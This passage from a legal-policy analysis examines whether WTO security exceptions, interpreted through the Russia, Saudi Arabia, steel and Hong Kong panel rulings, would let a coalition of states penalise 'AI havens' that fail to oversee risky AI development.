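To give states a real way off the list, the certification body would need to reassess a state promptly when it changed its law, and to accept a different system of oversight if it controlled the danger equally well. A haven might, for example, license data centres instead of developers. Careful firms would also need a way to enter the market while their government remained on the list, as boats with turtle excluders eventually did. That would weaken the pressure on the haven, because its best companies would have less reason to demand reform. But if the Coalition refused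 every such firm, it would repeat one of the faults the Appellate Body found in the original turtle rules.

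## Who decides whether a national security claim is valid?

A Coalition state that expects to lose under the general exceptions can turn to the security exceptions, which have no clause against arbitrary discrimination and let a member take whatever action "it considers necessary". The United States reads those words to mean that no WTO tribunal may review a security claim. If that were right, a Coalition state could defend any of the three penalties, even the tariff on garments and flowers, by invoking the exception. WTO panels have rejected that reading each time they have ruled on it, beginning with *Russia – Traffic in Transit* in 2019. But the 2019 panel still gave governments much more freedom than the general exceptions do.

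### The text of the exceptions

GATT Article XXI dates from 1947 and has three paragraphs:

- Paragraph (a) lets a member withhold information if it considers that disclosure would be contrary to its essential security interests.
- Paragraph (b) lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", and then lists three circumstances. The action may relate to (i) fissionable materials, which fuel nuclear weapons and reactors, or to (ii) the arms trade and trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment. Or the member may take it (iii) "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".
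- Paragraph (c) lets a member carry out its obligations under the United Nations Charter to maintain international peace and security.

Nearly all the argument is about paragraph (b), but paragraph (a) could help a Coalition state whose evidence about a haven's laboratories comes from its intelligence services, because it would let the state withhold that evidence from the panel. The state would then have to support its claim under paragraph (b) with whatever it was willing to reveal.

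*International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints this text alongside the versions in the other two agreements, and the differences are small. TRIPS Article 73 repeats the GATT text almost word for word. Article 73 would matter if a Coalition state stopped protecting the patents or copyrights of a haven's developers, but none of the three penalties involves that.

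GATS Article XIV *bis*, which would apply to penalty A, differs from GATT Article XXI in three ways. It does not mention the arms trade, since arms are goods, and its military heading covers services that provision a military establishment. Its nuclear heading adds "fusionable" materials. It also requires members to inform the WTO's services council, as fully as possible, when they take security measures and when they end them. A Coalition state that blocked a haven's AI services on security grounds would therefore have to notify the other members. Article XXI contains no such duty, although GATT's members adopted a decision in 1982 calling for much the same notice.

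The key words in paragraph (b) of the security exception are the same in GATT, GATS and TRIPS. In a dispute over the United Arab Emirates' measures against Qatar, the United States argued that the GATS and TRIPS clauses mirror GATT Article XXI(b) and are self-judging for the same reasons. Supporters of review also treat the clauses alike. No panel is known to have interpreted the GATS clause, but one would probably start from the rulings on the GATT and TRIPS clauses.

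### Three readings of one phrase

The general exceptions mostly excuse measures that are "necessary", whereas Article XXI(b) excuses measures that a member "considers necessary", so the drafters evidently meant to leave something to the member's own judgment. The dispute over self-judging is about how much, because the phrase "which it considers" could apply only to the word "necessary" or to the whole of paragraph (b).

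| What the member decides for itself | What a panel may still review | Who took this view in the Russian case |
|---|---|---|
| Whether its action is necessary | Whether the interest is an essential security interest, and whether a listed circumstance exists | Ukraine and, with more deference to governments, the European Union |
| That, and what its essential security interests are | Whether a listed circumstance exists | The panel, which added a duty of good faith |
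| Both of those, and whether a listed circumstance exists | Nothing | Russia and the United States |

#### The drafting in 1947

The clause began as an American draft for the charter of the International Trade Organization, which was never created. The 2019 panel reviewed the negotiating records, and Weiler and colleagues reproduce much of its account. The Americans disagreed over how far other governments should be able to question a security claim. One delegate thought it would be "far better to abandon all work on the Charter" than to let countries escape their obligations on the pretext of national security. That delegate's side won a vote, and the American proposal of 4 July 1947 let each state judge whether its measure was necessary, but not whether the other conditions existed.

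Later that month a Dutch delegate asked what "essential security interests" and "emergency in international relations" meant. The American delegate replied that an exception for any measure relating to a member's security interests would "permit anything under the sun". The drafters had therefore tried to cover real security needs without letting governments protect their industries "under the guise of security". As an example of an emergency, the American delegate cited the two years before the United States entered the Second World War, when it strictly controlled its imports and exports because of the fighting in Europe.

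This record counts against the present American position, since it shows that the list of circumstances was meant to prevent abuse. But the same delegate also said that nobody could deny a member's right, in wartime, to decide for itself what its security interests were, which goes further than Ukraine's reading allows.

#### Seventy years of restraint

For decades governments avoided putting the question to a tribunal. *Security Exception in WTO Law* describes a tradition of restraint in which members seldom challenged one another's security measures or invoked the exception as a defence. Still, in 1975 Sweden restricted footwear imports, arguing that it needed a shoe industry in case of war, and other governments doubted that the exception went that far. When Nicaragua complained about an American embargo in 1985, the United States accepted a panel only on terms that barred the panel from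 judging the American security claim.

The 2019 panel reviewed this history and found that governments had disagreed about what the exception meant, so their conduct could not settle the question. It also noted that governments had mostly invoked the emergency clause over armed conflict or an acute international crisis. The panel attached no legal significance to that pattern, but a Coalition that invoked the clause over unsupervised AI research would depart from past practice.

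### Ukraine's goods and Russia's roads

*Russia – Traffic in Transit* arose from the breakdown in relations between Russia and Ukraine in 2014. After a change of government in February, Ukraine chose closer economic ties with the European Union over membership of the Russian-led Eurasian Economic Union. Russia annexed Crimea, fighting began in eastern Ukraine, and several countries imposed sanctions on Russia. Russia responded by banning imports of food, farm products and raw materials.

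Ukraine complained about Russia's restrictions on goods in transit. From January 2016, road and rail cargo from Ukraine could cross Russia to Kazakhstan only if it entered from Belarus, which meant a detour around the Ukraine-Russia border. Russia later applied the same rule to cargo for Kyrgyzstan. The cargo also had to meet conditions on identification seals and registration cards at set control points on entry and exit.

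From July 2016, Russia banned Ukrainian goods bound for those countries from crossing its territory without special permission if the Eurasian Economic Union charged import duties on them or they were of the kinds covered by Russia's import bans. Ukraine also challenged restrictions from November 2014 that stopped goods under the import bans from crossing Russia from Belarus.

GATT Article V guarantees freedom of transit, and the panel later indicated that Ukraine would have established a breach of it in normal times. Russia hardly contested the breach. It argued that the panel had no jurisdiction because Russia had invoked Article XXI(b)(iii), the clause on war and other emergencies. In Russia's view, a member had sole discretion to decide what its security interests were, what protecting them required and whether an emergency existed. Russia said the panel should only record that it had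 invoked the exception.

The United States, a third party in the case, supported Russia on this point. It first argued that the panel lacked authority to review the claim. It later accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but called the issue "non-justiciable", meaning that a tribunal had no legal criteria for judging a state's view of its own security.

Ukraine replied that Article XXI was a defence like any other, which Russia had to prove. It argued that if Russia alone could decide whether the defence applied, Russia would be deciding the outcome of the case. The European Union agreed that a panel could fully review whether a war or emergency existed. It also said the state should have to explain why it thought its measure was necessary, and that the panel could check whether that view was plausible. China thought the panel could review the claim, but urged "extreme caution" to preserve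 governments' right to protect themselves.

### How the panel decided

#### Could it hear the case at all?

The panel first considered its own powers. An international tribunal has inherent authority to decide whether a dispute is within its jurisdiction, and the WTO's dispute rules make no special provision for security cases. Russia's objection depended on what Article XXI(b)(iii) meant, so the panel had to interpret the clause before ruling on the objection.

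The panel accepted that the grammar alone could support even the broadest reading, but rejected that reading for several reasons. The three listed circumstances limit a member's discretion, and they would have little purpose if the member could also decide whether they existed. They are also matters of fact. A tribunal can establish whether there is a war and whether a government acted during it. It can also check whether a measure relates to nuclear materials or military supplies, the other two circumstances.

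The panel also considered the purpose of the WTO agreements. Members join to get secure and predictable terms of trade, and those terms would be worth little if any government could suspend its obligations just by saying so. The 1947 record confirmed the panel's interpretation. The panel concluded that invoking the exception was not "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny".

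#### What is an emergency in international relations?

The panel next defined "emergency". The clause refers to "war or other emergency", so war is one example of a larger category. The other items on the list concern nuclear materials, arms and military supplies. The panel inferred that an emergency must raise the same kinds of interest, namely defence, military interests or the maintenance of law and public order. Political and economic disputes are a normal part of relations between states and do not qualify unless they raise such interests.

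Under this definition, an emergency exists if states are fighting or an armed conflict is latent, if a country or its surroundings have become generally unstable, or if there is "heightened tension or crisis". The panel readily found that one existed between Russia and Ukraine. By December 2016 the UN General Assembly had recognized that the situation involved armed conflict, and the sanctions on Russia were further evidence of its seriousness. Russia had introduced all the restrictions during the emergency.

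The panel considered responsibility for the emergency irrelevant to the exception, so a state can rely on a crisis that it helped to create. IELP Blog's *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019) calls the panel's definition of an emergency a low standard and suggests that any of the American military operations then under way would have met it. The post predicts that the United States would have more trouble connecting those operations with its tariffs on imported steel and aluminium, and the rest of the panel's test concerns that connection.

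#### Whose security interests, and how clearly stated?

Essential security interests are narrower than security interests in general. The panel tied them to the "quintessential functions of the state", which are to protect its territory and people from external threats and to maintain law and order at home. Which interests matter depends on a state's situation and how it sees the threats it faces, so the panel generally left each member to define its own.

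A government must define its essential security interests in good faith, as international law requires whenever states interpret or perform a treaty. It may not relabel an ordinary trade interest, such as protecting a local industry, as an essential security interest. It must describe the interest clearly enough to show that it is genuine. If there is fighting at the border, the interest is obvious. The further the situation is from armed conflict or a breakdown of public order, the more precisely the state must explain what it is protecting.

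Russia explained very little. At the second hearing it put its case as a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, loss of control over a border, refugees and foreign sanctions. Asked how close this was to the real situation, its representative said Russia was trying not to introduce information it could not disclose, then pointed to a passage in Ukraine's trade policy report that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the conflict in the east. The panel found this "minimally satisfactory", but only because the emergency was so close to war. A Coalition state should not expect so little explanation to be enough if its complaint is that a haven has failed to inspect its AI developers.

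#### Was the connection plausible?

The duty of good faith also applies to the link between the measure and the security interest. The panel asked only whether the restrictions were so remote from or unrelated to the emergency that Russia could not plausibly have adopted them to protect itself. It found that they were not. Most of them kept Ukrainian cargo from crossing an insecure border, and the 2014 bans were meant to stop traders from getting around import restrictions that Russia had adopted in response to sanctions. Some trade still crossed parts of the border, but that did not change the panel's conclusion.

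Once the connection was plausible, Russia alone could decide whether the restrictions were necessary. Ukraine could not win by showing that a milder measure would have protected Russia equally well. This is the exception's main attraction for a Coalition. If the Coalition relied on the general exceptions instead, a haven would argue at length that safety tests and foreign auditors could replace a ban. Under the 2019 ruling, that argument would matter only if it helped show that the security claim was implausible or insincere.

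#### The outcome

Russia won because the panel found that Article XXI(b)(iii) covered all the restrictions. WTO members adopted the report on 26 April 2019, which made it binding on Russia and Ukraine. It does not bind later panels, although they are supposed to take adopted reports into account. Neither side appealed, so the Appellate Body never considered the panel's reasoning.

Both parties claimed some success at the meeting to adopt the report. Russia said the ruling confirmed that members have discretion over security, but that this discretion does not cover mere protectionism. Ukraine still thought the restrictions were unjustifiable, but welcomed the finding that a panel could review them. The European Union, Canada, Australia and Mexico also supported review, though Australia stressed that panels should show real deference. The United States called the report "seriously flawed".

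### The American case against review

In the first of two recent papers on WTO reform, from December 2025, the United States argues that members always understood security judgments to be for governments to make, and that panels have only recently claimed the power to review them. It says that only a country itself can make the "subjective assessments" for its society of what its security interests are, whether they are essential and what action it considers necessary.

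Some members had pointed out an apparent inconsistency, since Washington objects when countries declare themselves "developing" to get special treatment. The December paper replies that development, unlike security, can be measured.

In the second paper, from March 2026, the United States calls litigation over essential security "futile" because no government would withdraw a measure it believes it needs for its protection. It argues that a ruling against such a measure would only draw the WTO into a political dispute that it cannot resolve. The paper also cites many bilateral and regional trade agreements that leave security judgments to governments.

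A version of this argument is reasonable for AI. Suppose a Coalition state's intelligence services conclude that a model in a haven could help someone attack its power grid. A panel of three trade specialists in Geneva is not well placed to second-guess them, particularly if the most important evidence is secret. The December paper makes the related point that economic security involves sensitive assessments that governments can share only with partners they trust. The state would also be unlikely to readmit the model just because the panel disagreed.

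The United States also raised two specific objections to the Russian ruling when members adopted the report. It said that the panel had dismissed the broad reading in a couple of sentences and then drawn conclusions about the whole article from the emergency clause alone. It also said that, since Russia had refused to substantiate a defence, the panel should have stopped once it decided that it could review the claim, but had instead "made Russia's case for it".

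The first objection is overstated. The panel concentrated on the emergency clause, the only one Russia had invoked, but it also discussed the clauses on nuclear materials and military supplies and the purpose of the agreements as a whole. The second objection has some force, because the panel assembled much of Russia's defence from public documents and Ukraine's own statements.

### The case for review

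Critics answer that an exception nobody can review would let governments evade the rules. A government that wanted to protect its shoe factories could put a tariff on foreign shoes and call shoes an essential security interest, and the exporting country could not pursue a claim of breach. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, a law review article, argues that neither the text of Article XXI nor its context supports the American position.

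In the running example, if a Coalition state could impose penalty C on security grounds without review, the haven could respond with its own security tariff on the Coalition state's machinery or wine. A panel would record both claims without judging them. The larger economy would usually win such an exchange, whether or not it had the better AI policy.

Critics of the broad reading have the better textual argument, though not by as much as they sometimes suggest. The drafters listed specific circumstances, and if they had wanted to leave everything to each government, they could have stopped after "essential security interests". The broad reading is still grammatically possible, and a defender could say that the list guides an honest government even if no tribunal enforces it.

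The trade agreements that the United States cites suggest the same thing. For example, the security exception in its agreement with Mexico and Canada lets a party apply measures that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and does not list the circumstances in which a party may do so. Governments that want that much freedom can evidently write it into an agreement.

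The drafting history also favours review of the listed circumstances, although it supports a generous approach to what a state regards as its security interests. The claim that members have always shared the American view is harder to accept, because the panel's survey found no common understanding. Several governments did say similar things when defending their own measures, as the American representative pointed out in 2019, but some of those governments have since taken the opposite view.

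In a later dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia, even Russia agreed that a panel should determine objectively whether an emergency exists. Brazil, Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United Arab Emirates agreed too, as Weiler and colleagues show. Of the third parties whose views they report, only Bahrain and the United States called the exception self-judging. In 2020 the panel followed the earlier ruling in Russia's case, and in 2022 other panels also rejected the American reading in disputes over US measures.

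The futility argument is stronger as a prediction than as an interpretation of the treaty. The IELP Blog post also doubted that the United States would comply if it lost over its steel and aluminium tariffs. But a Coalition would need many members besides the United States, including some that export a great deal under WTO rules and do not want a reputation for ignoring them. For those governments, it matters whether a panel can review the claim.

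The critics' position also has a weakness, because the 2019 test is loose. A panel that accepts hints and hypotheticals and asks only whether a measure is plausible will let some abuses through. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* suggests looking more closely at the instrument a government has chosen, because "national security" covers too many different aims to be a useful category. A ban on an AI model that could attack a power grid and a tariff on cut flowers might both serve the same stated aim, but they would work in very different ways. The plausibility test leaves some room for comparing instruments, though the 2019 panel did not need to examine the measures very closely.

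Members of a Coalition would also have to agree on what to argue. If the United States and the European Union imposed the same penalty on the same haven, and the haven sued both, the United States would probably tell its panel that its national security claim was beyond review. The European Union has argued for years that panels can review such claims, so it would have to state its security interest, produce evidence of an emergency and explain how the penalty was connected to it. The haven's lawyers would then ask why the United States had not offered similar evidence for the same policy.

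### What happened to the American proposal

In its March 2026 paper, the United States asked WTO members to adopt an authoritative interpretation of all three security exceptions. Under this interpretation, each member would decide for itself whether its action is necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances is present. If a member invoked an exception in a dispute, the panel would not review the claim, and its report would only note that the member had made it.

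This would resolve the dispute in favour of letting states judge their own security claims, as Russia argued unsuccessfully in 2019. A haven that challenged penalty A, B or C would receive a report stating that the Coalition state had invoked its security interests, but not ruling on whether the penalty was lawful.

*US seeks to terminate litigation of disputes involving security exceptions* (Kanth, 2024) reported that the Biden administration proposed ending such litigation in December 2024, in some of the same words the Trump administration later used. The main difference is what an injured country would get in return. IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) points out that the 2024 version directed that country to a "non-violation" claim, which can lead to compensation even when nobody has broken a rule. The Trump administration's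 2026 paper does not mention that remedy in its section on security, and the post asks whether Washington still supports it. Without it, a haven hit by a security tariff would have even less reason to bring a case.

An authoritative interpretation needs the votes of three-quarters of the WTO's members. At the ministerial conference in Yaoundé in late March 2026, ministers neither adopted the interpretation the United States had proposed nor formally rejected it. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports that the conference closed without an overall declaration.

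The American security proposal does not seem to have been near the centre of the talks. Kanth (2026), in *MC14 ends with no outcomes on key issues*, reproduces the draft declaration on WTO reform, which does not mention security. Its closest heading, "foundational issues", covers WTO principles and the balance of rights and obligations. Kanth reads that heading as a concession to the United States on other subjects, including most-favoured-nation treatment. The conference chair's summary and the Director-General's closing statement, both reprinted in *MC14 Reactions* (2026), also leave out the proposal, including from their lists of texts that ministers were sending back to Geneva for further work.

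Even the draft declaration failed, for reasons that had little to do with security. According to the Centre for European Reform, the United States refused to endorse it after talks on electronic commerce broke down. The Centre also notes that fisheries, agriculture and electronic commerce dominated the conference's agenda, even though trade is increasingly entangled with security and technology.

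Work on reform resumed in Geneva, but the security exceptions still had no track of their own. In October the WTO (2026) described four tracks: decision-making, foundational issues, development and the level playing field. The United States could raise its proposal under foundational issues or in the separate talks on dispute settlement. Those talks are moving slowly. Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) reports that in September members agreed that they first needed to relearn the history of the dispute system. On the other tracks, members are aiming for some outcome at the next ministerial conference, due in 2028. A Coalition that wanted to rely on the security exceptions before then would have to prepare for a panel to review its claim.

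## Would the danger from an AI haven count as a security emergency?

A Coalition state that invokes the security exceptions against a haven will usually have to prove an "emergency in international relations", because the other listed circumstances concern nuclear materials and military supplies. The 2019 panel easily found an emergency because Russia and Ukraine were close to war. Later panels faced less clear cases, and in 2022 they set a higher standard. Under the strictest version, a panel judges how badly relations between states have deteriorated, not how dangerous the underlying problem is. Lax AI laws alone would almost certainly not qualify, but an AI-enabled attack or an open break in relations might.

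### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the pirate broadcaster

On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic, consular and economic ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. It closed its borders to Qataris and expelled those already in the country. The United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt joined the blockade. That August beoutQ, a broadcaster operating in Saudi Arabia, began pirating programmes from beIN, a Qatari sports and entertainment company. Saudi lawyers risked legal trouble for helping beIN, and the authorities did not prosecute beoutQ.

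In *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights* (2020), the panel found that Saudi Arabia had breached TRIPS by keeping beIN from enforcing its rights in the civil courts and by failing to apply criminal penalties to beoutQ. Saudi Arabia relied on the TRIPS security exception. The panel divided the 2019 test into four questions, which Weiler and colleagues reproduce: whether there was an emergency, whether the state acted during it, whether the state described its security interests clearly enough, and whether its action was plausibly linked to those interests.

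Saudi Arabia argued that cutting all ties was "the ultimate State expression" of an emergency. Japan, a third party, called this circular, since a state could then create an emergency through the same measures it wanted to excuse. The panel accepted that a complete break could show an emergency, but it also relied on similar steps by other governments and on the accusations of terrorism. It took no position on whether the accusations were true and treated them as evidence of how bad relations had become. Under this approach, a Coalition state might not have to prove that a haven's model was as dangerous as its own intelligence services believed.

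Saudi Arabia said it was protecting itself from "terrorism and extremism". Qatar found this too vague, but the panel replied that the requirement was not very onerous.

The panel answered the fourth question differently for the two Saudi measures. It accepted keeping lawyers away from beIN because this fitted a wider policy of ending all contact between Saudis and Qataris. But prosecuting beoutQ would not have required anyone in Saudi Arabia to deal with a Qatari. The piracy also harmed rights holders from other countries, such as the European football body UEFA, which had sent evidence to the Saudi authorities. The panel saw no rational connection between tolerating the piracy and protecting Saudi Arabia, so the exception did not excuse it.

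WTO members never adopted the report. Saudi Arabia appealed to the non-functioning Appellate Body, and the two countries ended the dispute in 2022 after restoring relations. The ruling is still useful because it shows that a real emergency doesn't excuse everything a government does during it.

### Too much steel

In 2018 the United States put extra duties of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, with exemptions for several countries. It argued that excess production around the world threatened its metal industries and therefore its security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each complained. In December 2022 WTO panels rejected the American defence in all four cases because they found no emergency in international relations, as Third World Network reports.

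The American evidence in China's case included a 2018 G7 communiqué and a statement by the chair of an OECD ministerial meeting, both of which expressed concern about excess capacity. But the panel noted in its report (WTO, 2022) that both documents covered many other economic subjects, and that the OECD statement recorded an agreement to cooperate more closely in the WTO and elsewhere. Governments that plan to handle a problem through existing institutions do not seem to be in a crisis with one another.

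Like a steel glut, unsafe AI development builds up over years and results from the policies of many countries, though it may be far more dangerous. A Coalition state could submit many summit statements about AI risk, but they would prove only that governments are worried. If the haven had signed some of them, its lawyers would cite them as evidence that the two governments were still working together.

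### Hong Kong and the breakdown test

*US – Origin Marking* (2022) contains the most detailed definition of an emergency. In July 2020, after China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, the US president decided that the territory was no longer autonomous enough for separate treatment under several American laws. In August, according to the case note *United States–Origin Marking Requirement*, the United States announced that goods made in Hong Kong would have to carry the label "China". Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, complained. The panel agreed that the rule treated Hong Kong's goods worse than other countries' goods, so the United States needed a defence.

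The WTO panel compared the English text of the security exception with the equally authoritative French and Spanish texts, which refer to grave international tension. It concluded that an emergency is a situation "of the utmost gravity", in effect a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states or other participants in international relations. The panel described a scale running from friendly relations to complete collapse. Most political tensions, even fairly serious ones, would be too far from collapse to qualify. The panel also said that it would judge only how badly the events behind a crisis had damaged relations, not the merits of those events.

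The United States could show that many governments were alarmed. Twenty-one had signed a statement about attacks on press freedom in Hong Kong. Canada and the European Union shared the American concerns, and the European Union argued that significant elements pointed to an emergency. But the United States and Hong Kong still had agreements on taxation, parcel delivery and air services. Trade continued largely as before, at the same tariffs, and there was no evidence that any government had cut diplomatic ties. The panel found no emergency, so it did not consider whether the United States had an essential security interest or whether the label protected that interest.

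The United States rejected the rulings. According to Semafor's *WTO rules US can’t say Hong Kong products are made in China*, a spokesperson for the US Trade Representative said it did not intend to remove the labelling rule. Third World Network reports that the same spokesperson denied that the WTO had any authority to "second-guess" a member's response to security threats. In January 2023 the United States appealed the steel and Hong Kong reports to the non-functioning Appellate Body, so none became binding. A later panel could prefer the 2019 definition, but it would probably want grounds for ignoring the more recent reasoning.

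### How far did the definition narrow?

The 2019 panel's definition included "heightened tension or crisis" and general instability in or around a state. The Hong Kong panel did not think an emergency had to involve such instability, but it required tension severe enough to bring relations close to collapse. It thought the Russian and Saudi cases would have met its test.

The newer definition is broader in one respect. The 2019 panel had tied emergencies to defence, military or public order interests. The Hong Kong panel expected most emergencies to involve defence and military matters but did not require them to. A Coalition state would therefore not have to describe a model as a weapon, though it would still have to show how the model had affected relations between governments.

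A war between two countries may also create an emergency for a third. This could help a small Coalition member that joined its partners in penalizing a distant haven, but that member could not use an unrelated war to justify its AI policy. In Norway's steel case, the United States came close to arguing that a state could do this. USTR's *United States – Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminum Products* says that the words "taken in time of" describe the state's action, not its security interests. On that reading, a state might need only to act while some emergency was under way. The Russian and Saudi panels required more, asking whether each measure could plausibly protect interests arising out of the emergency itself.

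A narrow penalty is easier to defend than a broad one under the general exceptions, but under the breakdown test it suggests that relations are still working. If a Coalition state blocked a haven's AI but kept up flights, tax cooperation and ordinary trade, the haven would cite these as evidence against an emergency. The state would have a better case if it cut every tie over the same model. The duty of good faith should prevent a government from cutting ties just to qualify, though panels have not had to say how they would recognize a staged rupture.

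### Is a catastrophic risk an emergency?

Someone who thinks the exception covers AI havens can start from the 2019 panel's account of essential security interests, which include protecting a state's territory and people from external threats. On this view, a model that could help a stranger make a pathogen or disable a power grid is such a threat, wherever its servers are. The threat may also be urgent, because a training run can finish within months and a state that waits for an attack may lose its only chance to prevent one. The American delegate's 1947 example of an emergency gives this view some support, because in it the United States was not yet at war.

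Sceptics answer that careless AI development is an ongoing global hazard, whereas the clause covers emergencies between states. In the delegate's example, other countries were already fighting. If poor oversight were enough, a government would have an emergency with every country that had a reckless laboratory, including some of its own partners in the Coalition. The Hong Kong panel similarly warned that if tensions of any magnitude qualified, the clause would no longer be reserved for the gravest circumstances.

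Both sides are partly right, because they describe different parts of the test. Catastrophic AI risk fits quite well as an essential security interest. But panels look for an emergency first, and the importance of the interest can't make up for the lack of one. The Hong Kong panel accepted that members might count human rights and democracy among their essential security interests, but still required them to meet the article's other conditions.

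The sceptics therefore have the stronger legal argument, although the result makes little sense as safety policy. Two countries could be on excellent terms while a company in one built something that endangered the other. The threatened country could not then use the exception until the danger had ruined the relationship.

Governments can write a broader security exception than the WTO's. The exception in the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade agreement among 15 Asia-Pacific countries, also covers action to protect critical public infrastructure, including communications, power and water systems. That clause does not require an emergency. A Coalition state that feared for its power grid could use the clause in a dispute under that agreement, but not to excuse a breach of GATT or GATS.

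### Four situations

Whether the emergency clause would allow the penalties depends on what has happened between the Coalition state and the haven. The table covers only that clause, so a penalty that fails under it might still be allowed under the general exceptions. The table's entries are predictions from the decided cases, since no panel has applied the clause to AI.

| Situation | Is there an emergency? | A: ban on AI services | B: ban on goods made with the AI | C: tariff on unrelated exports |
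|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax rules, no incident | No | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Refusal to allow inspection of a very large training run | Probably not, unless a wider rupture follows | Probably fails; plausible after a rupture | Probably fails; less plausible than A after a rupture | Very likely fails |
| AI-enabled attack traced to the haven | Likely if the haven's government ordered it or protects the attackers | Strong | Good if the goods contain the model, doubtful otherwise | Weak |
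| Open hostility | Yes | Strong | Fairly strong | Possible as part of a general break in trade |

#### Lax rules and no incident

In the first situation, which is the running example, the two governments disagree about policy, as the United States and China did about steel, but nothing more has happened between them. The Coalition state would lose before the panel asked whether its penalties were connected to the danger.

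A sensible haven would try to keep its relations with the Coalition friendly. It makes money by selling to the Coalition's customers, so it has good reason to cooperate on tax, policing and aviation while refusing to regulate its AI developers. Each of those agreements would also help its case in a WTO dispute.

#### A refused inspection

Suppose chip sales suggest that the firm is preparing a training run a hundred times the cap, and the haven turns foreign inspectors away. If the haven never joined the AI treaty, it probably had no duty to let them in. The refusal would alarm the Coalition, but a WTO panel found that the situation in Hong Kong was not an emergency even though it had also caused widespread alarm.

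The Coalition state would need evidence of what happened next, such as withdrawn ambassadors, suspended agreements, military warnings or similar steps by governments outside the Coalition. The Hong Kong panel said a state must usually explain more the further the situation is from war. A short statement that the evidence is secret was almost enough for Russia, but it would probably not be enough here.

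If relations did come close to collapse, penalty A would be a plausible response because it would reduce the developer's income and keep the new model off the Coalition's market, but it would not stop the training run. Refusing to sell the haven advanced chips, which Trager and colleagues also propose, would be a more direct response if the developer still needed them.

#### An attack traced to the haven

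Suppose somebody uses the haven firm's model to shut down hospital computers across the Coalition state. The hospitals would face an emergency, but the clause requires an emergency in international relations. If the haven arrests the attackers, cuts off their access and hands over the firm's records, the two governments may cooperate more closely than before. A panel could then find that the attack was a serious crime but not an emergency in international relations.

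The Coalition state would have a much better case if the haven's government ordered the attack or refused to act against the people who carried it out. Penalty A would then block a service that attackers had already used against the state, and the state would not have to show that safety testing would be less effective. The case for Penalty B would be convincing for a pump whose controller runs the model, but doubtful for an ordinary steel pump designed with the model's help, since attackers could not use the pump itself in another attack.

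Timing could also matter, because the state must act during the emergency and may have banned the haven's AI years before the attack. The Saudi panel treated continuing measures as taken during an emergency, but beoutQ began its piracy after the break with Qatar, so those measures did not predate the emergency. A Coalition state with an older ban would be safer if it formally renewed the ban after the attack.

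#### Open hostility

The emergency is easy to prove if the two sides have expelled each other's diplomats, stopped flights and put troops on alert. It does not matter who caused it, or even whether AI was the cause. A Coalition state in a violent border dispute with a haven could plausibly refuse to let its banks and hospitals depend on the haven's AI, because the haven's government might order the firm providing it to switch it off or tamper with it.

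Penalty B would also be plausible for most goods, particularly if the Coalition state was cutting off other trade. But if the Coalition state penalized a hostile haven and ignored an equally careless friendly one, its AI policy would start to look like part of its quarrel with the hostile haven. The security exceptions do not forbid this selective treatment, but they give the Coalition no help against the friendly haven.

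### Why penalty C has the weakest connection

Even in an emergency, the state must show a plausible link between its penalty and its security. For penalty C, that link depends on four steps, any of which could fail: the tariff reduces sales of garments and flowers, exporters complain to the haven's government, the government tightens its AI laws, and developers become more careful.

The beoutQ ruling shows that a measure may fail if it has too little connection to the security interest it is meant to protect. Saudi Arabia had a genuine emergency and an accepted security interest, but leaving a pirate broadcaster unpunished did not serve its policy of avoiding contact with Qataris. A haven would similarly argue that taxing its flowers does nothing to keep dangerous AI out of the Coalition.

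The Coalition state could reply by citing the other half of the Saudi ruling, in which the panel accepted the restriction on lawyers because it belonged to a broad policy the government had announced at the start of the crisis. If a Coalition state broke off all trade with a hostile haven, stopping trade in shirts and flowers would be part of that policy too. The plausibility test is also easy to meet, and governments often use economic pressure in a crisis. Penalty C therefore has some chance in the fourth situation.

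A tariff fits poorly with a claim that the state imposing it must break off trade, because the goods keep arriving and the treasury collects money from them. The state would have a better argument if the haven's government used export taxes to pay for its army or a state AI programme, and a poor one if that government had merely failed to regulate a private company. The state would also have to show good faith, and a panel might suspect a trade interest behind the security claim if the state's own garment makers had spent years asking for protection.

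### Do the military and nuclear clauses cover AI models?

A Coalition state that can't prove an emergency might invoke the clauses on military supply and nuclear materials instead. The Hong Kong panel observed that these clauses describe areas of action and don't depend on how grave a situation is. The leading cases were all decided under the emergency clause, so the scope of the other two has to be inferred mainly from their wording.

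Advanced models are dual-use, meaning that the same system can help a hospital or a weapons laboratory, but that alone does not bring them within GATT's military clause. The clause covers goods other than arms only if the trade directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, so a possible military use is not enough. A drone that uses the haven's model to choose targets is an implement of war, but a farm pump is not, even if the model that designed it could also design a missile. Garments would be covered only if the haven was selling something like army uniforms.

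Under the GATS version, a subscription sold to a company that designs fighter jets for the Coalition state might count as provisioning a military establishment, because the clause includes indirect supply, but one sold to a hospital does not. The state could probably use this clause to keep the haven's AI out of its defence industry without proving an emergency. Most of penalty A would still need another defence, since it also covers banks, schools and private customers.

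If the haven's own army uses the model, the Coalition state could go further and argue that every foreign subscription helps pay for a military system. This would stretch "indirectly" a long way, because almost any export raises some money that a government can tax and spend on its army. A ban on selling chips to the haven's army fits the clause much better, since the chips would supply a military establishment directly.

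The nuclear clause is even narrower. It covers only actions "relating to" fissionable materials, and model weights and chips are not fissionable materials. The 2019 panel noted that the Appellate Body had read the same two words in the general exceptions to require a "close and genuine relationship of ends and means". A ban on a model built to help people enrich uranium might meet that standard, but a ban on every AI service from an uncertified state would not, because hardly any customers would use those services for nuclear work. GATS lists slightly more materials, but this makes no practical difference here.

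The trade agreement between Canada and the European Union has a wider military clause, which mentions services and technology and covers supplies to a "military or other security establishment". The clause could cover AI sold to an intelligence agency, but whether it applies still depends on who is being supplied.

### What the June 2026 directive shows

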